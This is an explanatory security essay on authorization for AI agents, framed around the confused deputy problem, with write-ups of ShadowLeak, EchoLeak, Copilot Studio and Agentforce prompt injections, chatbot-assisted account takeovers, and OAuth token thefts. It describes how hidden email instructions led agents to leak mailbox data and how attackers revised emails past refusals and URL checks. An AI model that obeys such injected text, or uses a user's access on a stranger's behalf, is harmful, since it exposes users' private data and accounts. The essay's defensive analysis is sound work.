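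The model still matters. Schneier (2026) argues in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. In an interview with Krebs on Security, threat researcher Ian Goldin compares chatbots to human support staff, whom attackers have long talked into giving them access to other people's accounts.

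Schneier's argument is strong against any design in which the model decides whether the requester is the account owner, but weaker if ordinary code decides and the model can't override it. A commenter under his post suggests that the function that sends reset links should accept only addresses already on the account, and that the model should never have access to the secret codes in those links. An attacker who persuaded the assistant to help then still wouldn't receive the link or its code. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift gave Reuters much the same diagnosis: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

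Some owners really have lost their old email address, and such a rule sends them back to a slower process. That process needs its own proof of ownership, which can also fail. The Decoder reports that some attackers got past an automated identity check as well.

The incident was therefore an authentication failure that produced a confused deputy, because a deputy that hasn't identified the requester can't determine whose authority the request should carry.

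### Five candidates for principal

An agent system contains several parties whose authority might matter. In their 2026 review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues arrange them in a hierarchy of five layers, numbered from zero:

| Layer | Maya's assistant | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human user or data subject | Maya | The account's owner |
| 1. Operator, which sets up the agent | The assistant's vendor | Meta |
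| 2. Orchestrator, the agent that plans the task | The assistant | The support assistant |
| 3. Sub-agents, which carry out parts of it | A search agent, for example | None reported |
| 4. Tool endpoint, which performs the action | Gmail or the file store | The password reset system |

Surapani and colleagues regard the human at the top as the source of legitimate authority. Every later action should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to trace and contest it. The operator chooses the tools and supplies the credentials, and its policy may prohibit something the user wants. The orchestrator and its sub-agents need their own identities so that others can limit and audit them, but a model's decision to call a tool doesn't authorize the call. The tool also counts as a principal because it has its own rules and obligations.

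The top layer combines "human users or data subjects", which works for Maya because she both gives the instructions and owns the mailbox. At Meta, the attacker gave the instructions, but the account belonged to someone who took no part in the conversation. A system that treats whoever is typing as the human principal can therefore give an attacker authority over someone else's account, however carefully it limits the layers below.

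The review's list of adversaries similarly distinguishes a malicious user who gives instructions beyond their authority, at layer 0, from an outsider who controls an email or web page that a tool returns, at layer 4. Meta's attackers belong to the first group. Outsiders use indirect prompt injection, in which, as the review puts it, layer 4 content borrows layer 0 authority.

To deal with both, Surapani and colleagues keep two separate records. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where each piece of content came from. When the agent tries to use a tool, the system should check both graphs to see whether the chain of delegation covers the action and whether the content that prompted the action was allowed to do so. The mailbox appears in both graphs, because Maya has authorized the assistant to use it and strangers can write to it.

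Authority can also expand by accident when one agent delegates to another. An orchestrator may give a sub-agent only a summary of the task and a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service can then verify which program is calling but can't connect the call to anything Maya approved. The review calls this the transitive delegation problem. For instance, a sub-agent that Maya's assistant starts only to summarize a document shouldn't inherit permission to change it.

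### Acting as itself, as the user or for the user

Suppose Maya's assistant opens the board presentation in her company's file store. It can identify itself there in three ways:

| Arrangement | Whose permissions the file store checks | What its log records |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity | The agent's | The agent opened the file |
| Impersonation | Maya's | Maya opened the file |
| Delegation | Maya's, and the agent's too if the store is set up to check them | The agent opened the file for Maya |

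**Service identity** suits work that belongs to no one user, such as a nightly backup. It becomes dangerous when many people can send the agent requests, because the agent needs enough permissions to serve all of them and the file store can't tell them apart. An employee who isn't allowed to read the presentation could ask the agent for it, and the store would allow the request. The agent's own software then has to do every check on the requester, as it did at Meta.

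Meta's count of victims also illustrates the problem with records, because the company could identify resets that went through the tool but couldn't fully separate the attackers' resets from the owners'.

**Impersonation** limits the agent to what Maya may do, so it can't open a colleague's private files for her. But if the agent deletes something by mistake, the log entry is the same as if Maya had deleted it herself, and the company can't restrict the agent without also restricting her. An agent that logs in with her password or session cookie impersonates her in this way. An ordinary OAuth token comes close, because the service treats the request as Maya's even though the token may identify the application that obtained it.

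**Delegation** keeps both identities. In the notation of Gallo's definition, a service can allow operation *o* on resource *r* for a user *U* and an agent *A* only if

(*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*U*) ∩ Priv(*A*).

The agent can't do anything that Maya isn't allowed to do or that the company has closed to agents. This rule excludes the classical confused deputy if the system has identified *U* correctly. The company might let Maya delete files but not let any agent do so. Outside services can likewise restrict agents they want to keep out, but this becomes contentious when the agent runs on the user's own device.

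### Token exchange and the "act" field

OAuth has had a standard way to express delegation since January 2020, when the IETF published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693. It lets a program trade one token for another that suits the next service. For the board presentation, the exchange could go like this:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Maya, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It also names the file store and the scope it needs.
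2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya. Her token can help here, since an optional "may_act" field can name the party allowed to act for her.
3. The server issues a new token for the file store, which the assistant attaches to its request.

The new token might contain these fields, among others:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
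  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": { "sub": "presentation-agent" }
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer and "aud" the audience. The outer "sub", short for subject, names the person for whom the agent is acting, and "act" names the agent. If the assistant leaves out the actor token, the server usually issues a token without "act". The token then identifies only Maya to the file store, which is impersonation. The standard supports both arrangements, and whoever runs the system chooses between them.

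A chain of agents produces nested fields. If the presentation agent passes the job to a search agent and the search agent exchanges the token again, the field becomes:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "search-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "presentation-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one. Under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and this current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. The file store could therefore record the whole chain but would not be allowed to refuse a request on the grounds that the presentation agent was untrusted. When the authorization server issues the token, it has to apply any rule that blocks requests based on earlier actors.

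In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that agents should stop impersonating users and instead act under delegated authority that identifies both the user and the agent. It judged existing standards adequate for fairly simple agents within one organisation, but saw gaps where agents work across organisations, continue without the user present, or pass tasks to other agents. Surapani and colleagues similarly rate OAuth's support for longer delegation chains as only partial.

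The Foundation's preference is right for an assistant like Maya's, mainly because it lets a company investigate or block one agent without locking out its user. It wouldn't have protected the Instagram accounts by itself, because Meta's authorization server would still have had to verify that the requester was the owner before issuing a token with the owner in "sub". If the server had accepted the attacker's claim without checking it, the log would have recorded that the assistant reset the password on the owner's behalf.

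The two fields also don't show whether Maya or a stranger's email prompted a request.

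## ShadowLeak and agents that read mail with the user's token

The attackers in the Meta case typed their requests to the assistant themselves. A stranger who wants something from Maya's mailbox can't log in to her assistant, but can send her an email and wait for the assistant to read it. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware showed that such an email could be enough to extract personal data from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT.

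Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In Radware's test, a user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. One of those emails came from the attacker and contained instructions that a human reader would not notice. The agent read it with the rest, took an employee's name and address from a different message, and sent both to a server the attacker controlled. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

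The agent had a valid token for the mailbox, and the user had asked it to read the mail, so Google had no reason to refuse. The outgoing request needed no token, since anyone may open a web page. Neither step broke a rule that Google or OAuth could enforce, and nothing checked whether information from this mailbox was allowed to go to that address.

The email falsely stated that the assistant had full authorization for what it was about to do, and the model had no separate record of authorizations to check this against. At first, the model refused Radware's more direct attempts, and the browsing tool treated the attacker's address as suspicious. But these restrictions worked inconsistently, and the researchers revised the email until the attack succeeded every time.

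Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware made the flaw public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same attack worked 50% of the time in testing, while Radware reports 100%. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email or of the agent. Either rate would be high enough for an attacker, who can send another email at almost no cost.

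### A leak from OpenAI's servers

Many companies inspect the traffic that leaves their network. A web gateway can block requests to unknown sites, software on a laptop can monitor outgoing files, and browser policies can restrict which pages load. All of these work only if the data passes through a device or network the company controls.

In ShadowLeak, the mail went from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and the stolen details went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. Neither transfer went through Maya's laptop, which could have been switched off. Her employer's gateway would have recorded, at most, that she was using ChatGPT. Nothing on her screen showed the leak either, because the agent could send the data without displaying anything.

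Of the companies involved, only OpenAI handled both the mail and the outgoing request, so only OpenAI could have compared them.

Radware suggests that companies remove invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but concedes that this is much less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated into acting for them. Such a filter also wouldn't remove the same instructions written in visible text. Radware prefers software that monitors an agent's actions and compares them with the user's goals. It had a commercial interest in recommending this, because it was recruiting testers for its own product of this kind. Its account of what is visible on a company's network doesn't depend on that interest, because it follows from where the data travelled.

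Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expects the same pattern to work with any connector that brings outside text into the agent. Its examples include shared documents, calendar invitations, chat messages and software project descriptions.

### Whose authority the agent used

In Hardy's story, the customer who ran the compiler also chose the file it overwrote. In ShadowLeak, Maya starts the agent, but the email's author chooses which details it should look for and where it should send them. The author therefore corresponds to Hardy's customer, and Maya to Tymshare, whose authority the deputy misused.

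Maya is the principal for every request the agent makes with her token. In Gallo's definition, the email's author is *U*, the agent is *D*, and the privilege is permission to read Maya's mailbox, which Maya has and the author lacks. The only doubtful condition is that *U* must send a request to *D*. The author sent the email to Maya, and it became a request only because the agent treated it as one. Karp's definition avoids this difficulty, since the agent used its permissions on a resource that someone else had designated.

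This reading appears in several of the works discussed earlier. The review by Surapani and colleagues describes tool content as borrowing the user's authority, and David C's article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead defines indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy as separate problems.

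Their framework asks which pieces of text caused an action and where each piece came from. It divides sources into authenticated ones, such as a user who has logged in, and unauthenticated ones, such as web pages. It also has a set *R* of permissions, and a function *H*ₐ that equals 1 if an action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

- **Indirect prompt injection:** at least one source of the instructions behind an action is unauthenticated, and *H*ₐ = 0.
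- **Confused deputy:** an authenticated user *U* asks for something that requires access to a resource *r*, where (*U*, *r*) ∉ *R* but (agent, *r*) ∈ *R*.

ShadowLeak meets the definition of indirect prompt injection, because a stranger's email caused an action that did nothing for Maya's research, but not that of a confused deputy, because Maya is the authenticated user and may read her own mail. In the paper's example of a confused deputy, which involves no hidden text, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access and answers.

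Separating the two problems is useful because they need different fixes. The delegation rule that requires a privilege to be in Priv(*U*) ∩ Priv(*A*) stops the salary leak, because the agent may then use only permissions that the employee also has. The same rule does not stop ShadowLeak as long as the system treats Maya as *U*. It would block the request if the system treated the email's author as *U*, but the system has no reliable way to determine that the request came from the author. According to Siu and colleagues, identifying which text caused an action is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and a text's influence is a matter of degree.

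Their definition of prompt injection also allows for legitimate outside instructions. If Maya asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the recipe may specify the oven temperature. The website is unauthenticated, but the instruction serves her task, so *H*ₐ = 1 and no injection has occurred.

However, this exception conflicts with another of their examples, in which a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients and the recipe page tells it to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. Yet their formal condition accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever *H*ₐ = 1, so it allows the page's choice of card. The case is easier to explain as a confused deputy problem, because the recipe page has no authority over Maya's cards and the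 agent used hers at the page's direction.

The definitions divide the cases as follows, if an email or web page can count as a request under Gallo's definition:

| Case | Indirect prompt injection (Siu and colleagues) | Confused deputy (Siu and colleagues) | Confused deputy (Gallo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for salaries | No | Yes | Yes |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recipe page chooses the card | No | No | Yes |
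| Meta's support assistant | No | No, if the attackers were not logged in | Yes |

The Meta case fits neither of the narrower definitions because the attackers asked openly for what they wanted, but the system had not established who they were.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy are best seen as overlapping problems. Prompt injection produces a confused deputy when the model uses authority that the injected text's author lacks. An injected sentence that only makes a summary more flattering to a product needs no such authority, so it does not create a confused deputy. Conversely, Tymshare's compiler became a confused deputy without any language model. ShadowLeak is both, and treating it as a confused deputy problem makes clear that the fix had to stop the agent from using Maya's mail access for someone else.

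### What the repairs closed

By March 2026, OpenAI had described a check called Safe Url, which covers searches and page visits in Deep Research as well as other parts of ChatGPT. The check is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

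This is close to the check that was missing in ShadowLeak. Because it applies to the outgoing request, it can still work after an email has influenced the model. However, the agent still reads strangers' text and bases its actions partly on it, and the protection depends on detecting private information correctly. The confirmation screen also relies on Maya to recognise an address she shouldn't trust.

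OpenAI says it doesn't depend on filtering incoming mail. Some companies sell an "AI firewall", which classifies text as hostile or harmless before the agent reads it. OpenAI reports that these systems don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company limits its losses with a cap on refunds that applies whatever the worker believes.

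EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, also began with an email from outside. Copilot can read a company's mail and documents, and the email could influence what it did with them. In this case, though, the data left when the user's own software displayed content, such as an image, from an address the attacker had chosen. Microsoft fixed the reported flaw on its servers. Vendors can also limit the addresses from which their software loads images, and Radware notes that this constrains an attacker considerably, though not perfectly. But such a limit covers only what the user's software displays, and Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open from OpenAI's servers.

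CVE-2026-21520 is a flaw in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* explains that hostile text in one field of a SharePoint form could override the agent's instructions, and that the data then left through a connected email tool. The sender didn't need an account. The agent got its authority from the business that set it up and connected its tools, so this case is closer to Meta's than to Maya's.

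According to Claw Times, Capsule Security reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times also says the patch did not fully prevent leaks. This may be a misunderstanding, since Adversa AI describes controls that detected the leak but did not block it, which could refer to Capsule's original test. It is therefore unclear whether the patch fully fixed the flaw. The general weakness remains, because an agent built with Copilot Studio may still have to read forms that strangers have filled in.

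MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies the flaw as command injection, meaning that a program failed to neutralize special elements in a command. The label fits SQL injection better than it fits an agent, because a form written in ordinary English has no special elements to neutralize.

CSO Online (2026) reports that Capsule found a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, where the attacker's text came through a public sales enquiry form. Salesforce told VentureBeat that it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it made human confirmation the default for actions by email. The confirmation step probably matters more than the repair because it also applies to attacks not yet reported.

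### Success rates in late 2026

These repairs would be unnecessary if models never followed a stranger's instructions. Models have become much better at refusing such instructions, and the newest figures are the best evidence for the view that better models will solve the problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports two tests of indirect prompt injection. In the company's own test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, measured per query, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell by a factor of about eighteen. In another test, OpenAI placed instructions for improper actions on a simulated message board. Sol followed them in 52% of cases and Astra in none.

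OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models. The company uses it both to supply the attacks in its own injection test and to train its models to resist attacks. Astra was therefore trained against the kind of attacker used to test it, and an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

The other test in the system card used attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public prompt injection competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. For Astra, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks aimed at results such as data theft and unauthorized payments. When the attacker had up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra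 and 27.0% for Sol.

An independent test gives results of the same order. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent leaked data or did other serious harm. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the test to succeed against current models, so its rates don't show how often ordinary users suffer an attack. They do allow a comparison between companies:

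| Test | Attempts | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attacks by GPT-Red | 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, selected competition attacks | Up to 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| | Up to 15 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, professional tasks | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| | 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| | 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |

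PromptArmor's margins of error are between about two and four percentage points for the best models, so the order of Astra and Fable could easily be due to chance. The gap between these two and models much further down the ranking, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, is too large to be explained that way. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original test, and in half of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model that anyone can download. A company that builds its assistant on a cheaper or older model gets much less protection than the best figures suggest.

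Newer models don't always do better. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models score too high on it to be told apart. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same problem with commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score may reflect a weak attacker.

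Safeguards around the model can also make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

### What a small rate means for a mailbox

Suppose that each hostile email has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. If Maya's assistant reads *n* of them, the probability that at least one succeeds is

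1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With Astra's 0.21%, this comes to 19% for 100 hostile emails, 50% for 330 and 88% for 1,000. The thousands of ordinary messages in Maya's mailbox don't add to *n*. Most people probably still receive few well-made attacks, but the senders, not Maya, determine how many arrive.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the risk to one mailbox. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt against a model Anthropic released in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. Evidently, nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

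For an attacker who is content with any victim, it doesn't matter whether the assistants' failures are independent. If someone sent one email to a million people whose assistants each had a 0.21% chance of obeying it, about 2,100 assistants would obey on average either way. Real numbers could be much lower, because these rates come from strong attacks in test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise notes that Sol's figures do not measure the probability of a breach in actual use.

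They could also be higher, because the average covers many attacks and an attacker has no reason to send any but the best. Radware's early emails failed, and an average that included them would have made Deep Research look fairly safe just before the final version succeeded every time.

A model's refusal depends on how the malicious request is worded, a weakness that the web's defences against CSRF mostly don't have. A bank that checks the Origin header rejects every request from a hostile site, however persuasive the page is.

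Employers already accept a similar risk from people, who also fall for deceptive emails. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such deception better than a human, and the figures for 2026 make that plausible. For an assistant that only drafts replies for Maya to read, a failure rate well below 1% may be good enough. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that can read a whole mailbox and send data out unattended. An email that deceives one employee often fails with the next because employees differ, but an agent's users all depend on the same model. Anyone else who had found ShadowLeak could have exploited it for about six weeks after Radware reported it in June 2025.

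## Token brokers and the theft of stored tokens

Unlike the ShadowLeak attacker, who was able to use a token without obtaining it, thieves in August 2025 stole tokens from a company that stored them for hundreds of other companies.

Salesloft makes sales software, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Businesses connect Drift to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for those services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and AWS access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail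 in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected. Austin Larsen, a Google researcher, later made the stronger claim to The Record that there were at least 700 victims.

Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account, where it kept code. According to the statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruders had access to that account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

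On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft indicated at first that customers who had not connected Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had stolen the email tokens, revoked those tokens and switched off Drift's connection to Workspace. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Each service can revoke only the tokens it accepts, so stolen tokens that nobody has identified can keep working.

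The thieves presented the tokens to Salesforce directly and did not have to mislead Drift's chat agent, so none of this involved a confused deputy. Requests made through a misled agent would have come from Drift's own servers, but Larsen and colleagues listed unfamiliar programs and internet addresses behind these requests. Many of the addresses were in Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

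### The stolen token at Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 began at Context.ai, which had released an "AI Office Suite" the year before with agents that users could let act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its AWS environment in March and shut the environment down. In April it learned, partly from the web hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the environment did not revoke tokens that had already been copied.

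At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, then their Vercel account, and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

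Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but the point is fair. A narrower grant would have given the thief less access, and a rule against unapproved applications might have prevented the grant. Neither company describes a program that the attacker misled, so the incident is still comparable to Drift.

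Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* connects Drift with two later thefts, at Gainsight in November 2025 and at Klue in June 2026. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) explains that the attackers got into Klue with an old testing credential that nobody had deactivated. They then added code that collected the tokens.

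### How a broker handles a request

Guarding tokens was incidental to what Salesloft and Klue sold. A token broker specialises in guarding tokens and can also keep them away from the agent.

Suppose that the vendor of Maya's assistant uses Composio, the broker mentioned earlier. Composio's *Agent credentials at scale* and Composio's *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* describe most of the following process:

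1. Maya links her Gmail. The broker goes through the OAuth exchange on its own servers and encrypts the tokens in its vault. It gives the assistant's software only a reference to the connection.
2. Maya asks for her March invoices. The model writes a request with the name of an action and its parameters, such as a mailbox search and the search terms. The software sends this to the broker with the reference.
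3. The broker checks whether the caller may use this connection for this action. In the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested, ordinary code makes this decision and the model has no part in it.
4. The broker retrieves the token in an isolated environment, attaches it to the request and sends the request to Gmail.
5. Gmail replies to the broker, which passes the result to the assistant without the token.

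A hostile email can't get the model to reveal a token the model never received. A reference to the token should be useless to a thief who can't also log in to the broker as the vendor.

This separation is lost if the broker returns the token on request. Until May 2026, software that asked Composio for a connection's details could also receive the access token if the developer had turned off a setting that masked secrets. Some developers may have wanted the token so they could call Gmail directly. But this put the token in the developer's own software, and how the developer had written that software determined whether an agent could read it. Composio now removes access tokens from these replies regardless of the setting.

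Another broker design comes from agentgateway, software that relays agents' requests to outside services. Its token vault has to stay secure even if an intruder takes over the controller, the component that manages it. *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026) describes three ways to stop such an intruder from reading every user's credentials. They build on envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the stored data and a second key encrypts the first. The second key never leaves a key management service, so someone who copies the vault can't decrypt it.

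An intruder who controls a running component may still be able to ask the key service to decrypt data. Agentgateway's third mode therefore requires a broker to approve access before the key service decrypts anything. Posta later wrote a separate article about when this method stops scaling and a variant that avoids the problem.

### The breach at Composio

Composio suffered a breach of its own on 21 May 2026. The attackers first got control of an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failing connectors. They used it to gain wider access and eventually could run their own code in the environment where Composio executed tools. The AI tool may have been a confused deputy inside the broker, since it had authority the attackers lacked, but Composio (2026) gives too little detail to be sure.

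The attackers obtained tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few dozen others. Composio puts this at about 0.3% of its active connections, so it must have held tokens for roughly 1.7 million, which made it an attractive target.

Some victims had probably never heard of Composio, because they had linked their accounts through another company's product, such as the agent platform Hyperagent. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach exposed a small number of customers' GitHub tokens, although nobody had broken into Hyperagent's own systems.

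The attackers also stole the Gmail tokens of some Composio employees. Certain internal systems let staff log in through an emailed link, so anyone who could read their email could log in too. A token for a mailbox can therefore give access to accounts outside Google.

Cleanup was slow because a broker depends on many other companies. Composio revoked tokens for about a hundred services and asked more than fifty providers to cancel credentials. It could not revoke some connections, which it says were under 5% of the total. Google, for instance, refuses to revoke some tokens that a company's administrator approved, even though they still work. Deleting a connection at Composio does not necessarily cancel its token, so a stolen token may still work after the user deletes the connection.

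A broker also introduces a new credential, the API key that each vendor uses to identify itself to the broker. The attackers probably had access to a cache containing 5,241 of these keys. Composio cancelled them, then deleted every key created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on 22 May, which broke the software of any customer who had not switched to a new key.

Composio lists envelope encryption and the token-attaching process described above among the changes it made after the breach. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* also describes an option for customers to hold the encryption keys, which also limits what the broker's own operator can read.

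### Short-lived, narrow and sender-constrained tokens

Any token store can leak, but a short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, unless the thief can renew it. The Hacker News reports that the Drift thieves also took refresh tokens, and their campaign lasted at least ten days. Expiry evidently didn't stop them, either because they could renew the tokens or because the tokens stayed valid long enough.

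A narrow scope limits what a thief can do in the time available. It is also the only one of these properties that restricts a misled agent, since an assistant with a read-only token can't delete Maya's mail, no matter who tells it to.

Sender-constrained tokens address copying more directly. Unlike an ordinary access token, a sender-constrained token works only together with proof that the sender is the client that obtained it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an IETF standard from 2023, does this with a pair of keys:

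1. The client creates a private key *k* and a matching public key *K*, and proves to the authorization server that it has *k*.
2. The server issues a token that contains *H*(*K*), a fingerprint of the public key.
3. With each request, the client sends the token, *K* and a statement signed with *k*. The statement covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
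4. The service computes *H*(*K*), compares it with the value in the token and uses *K* to verify the signature.

A thief who copies the token but not *k* can't sign a new request. A copied signature is of little use because it is valid for only one kind of request to one address and soon expires.

DPoP would have protected Drift's customers only if the private key *k* had been stored where the thieves couldn't copy it. If a server stores the key with the token, an intruder can steal both. Special hardware can sign with a key without revealing it, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to get requests signed until they lose that control. Dantuluri and Sundi found the same limit in their broker, where a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. DPoP also requires support from the outside service, and a broker can't make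 Gmail or Salesforce provide it.

After its breach, Composio limited each customer's existing API keys to internet addresses that the customer had used in the previous two weeks. This cruder restriction makes a copied key harder to use, but it also locks out honest customers whose address changes.

### What happens when the agent is misled

Now suppose the vault is secure, the token lasts five minutes and DPoP protects it, but a stranger's email leads Maya's assistant to search her mailbox for contracts and forward them. The assistant sends the broker a well-formed request with the right reference. If the policy lets the assistant search and forward mail, the broker attaches her token, signs the request if necessary and returns the result.

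| Measure | Against a thief with a copied token | Against a misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token in a broker | Prevents theft from the agent, but not from the broker | None |
| Short lifetime | Ends access at expiry, unless the thief can renew | None, because the broker renews the token |
| Narrow scope | Limits what the thief can do | Limits what the agent can do |
| DPoP | Blocks the thief, unless they also have the key | None, because the rightful client signs |
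| Policy check at the broker | None if the thief goes straight to the service | Blocks actions outside the policy |

The policy check is the most promising of these for the confused deputy problem, because every request passes through the broker before it reaches Gmail. But a rule that allows forwarding mail allows it for the stranger's purposes too. To prevent that, the broker would need a record of what Maya had asked for, which the reference, action and parameters don't include.

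Composio has since introduced a product called Firewall, which checks an agent's actions and tool results against the user's intent and the developer's limits. Developers can state their limits exactly, but Firewall has to infer the user's intent and may infer it incorrectly.

### Credentials in AgentCore's sandbox

Some agents still run code that can access credentials. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, whose token vault had the account-linking flaws described earlier, also offers a Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents can run programs. Customers can attach an AWS role to the sandbox so that these programs can use other AWS services, which makes the role's temporary credentials available inside the sandbox.

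In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published two flaws that could expose those credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the problem to a helper function in Amazon's software kit. The function installs extra software packages in the sandbox, but it didn't check package names strictly enough, so a specially written name could make the sandbox run an attacker's commands. The attack worked only if text that the attacker could influence reached the function, the software kit was a vulnerable version, and the customer had attached a role.

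The flaws did not expose users' tokens in AgentCore's vault or breach the sandbox's boundary. The damage depended on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker's requests might look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs, because they would carry the application's own credentials.

This case combines misuse and theft. The helper was a confused deputy because it used its authority in the sandbox to run a command that someone else had chosen, and that command could then copy the credentials. If a broker outside the sandbox had attached the credentials to approved requests instead, the sandbox would have held no credentials for the attacker's commands to copy, though those commands might still have sent permitted requests.

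Amazon needed two attempts to fix the problem. Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that the first fix came out in April and that BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia found a way around it. The second followed in July. Amazon announced the flaws in *CVE-2026-12530* (AWS, 2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (AWS, 2026). It tells customers to upgrade, and warns those who can't upgrade not to give the function untrusted or model-generated input. This advice is awkward for an agent that writes its own programs and chooses its own packages. BeyondTrust's recommendation to attach no role unless the code needs one is probably more useful, because it also limits the harm from undiscovered flaws.

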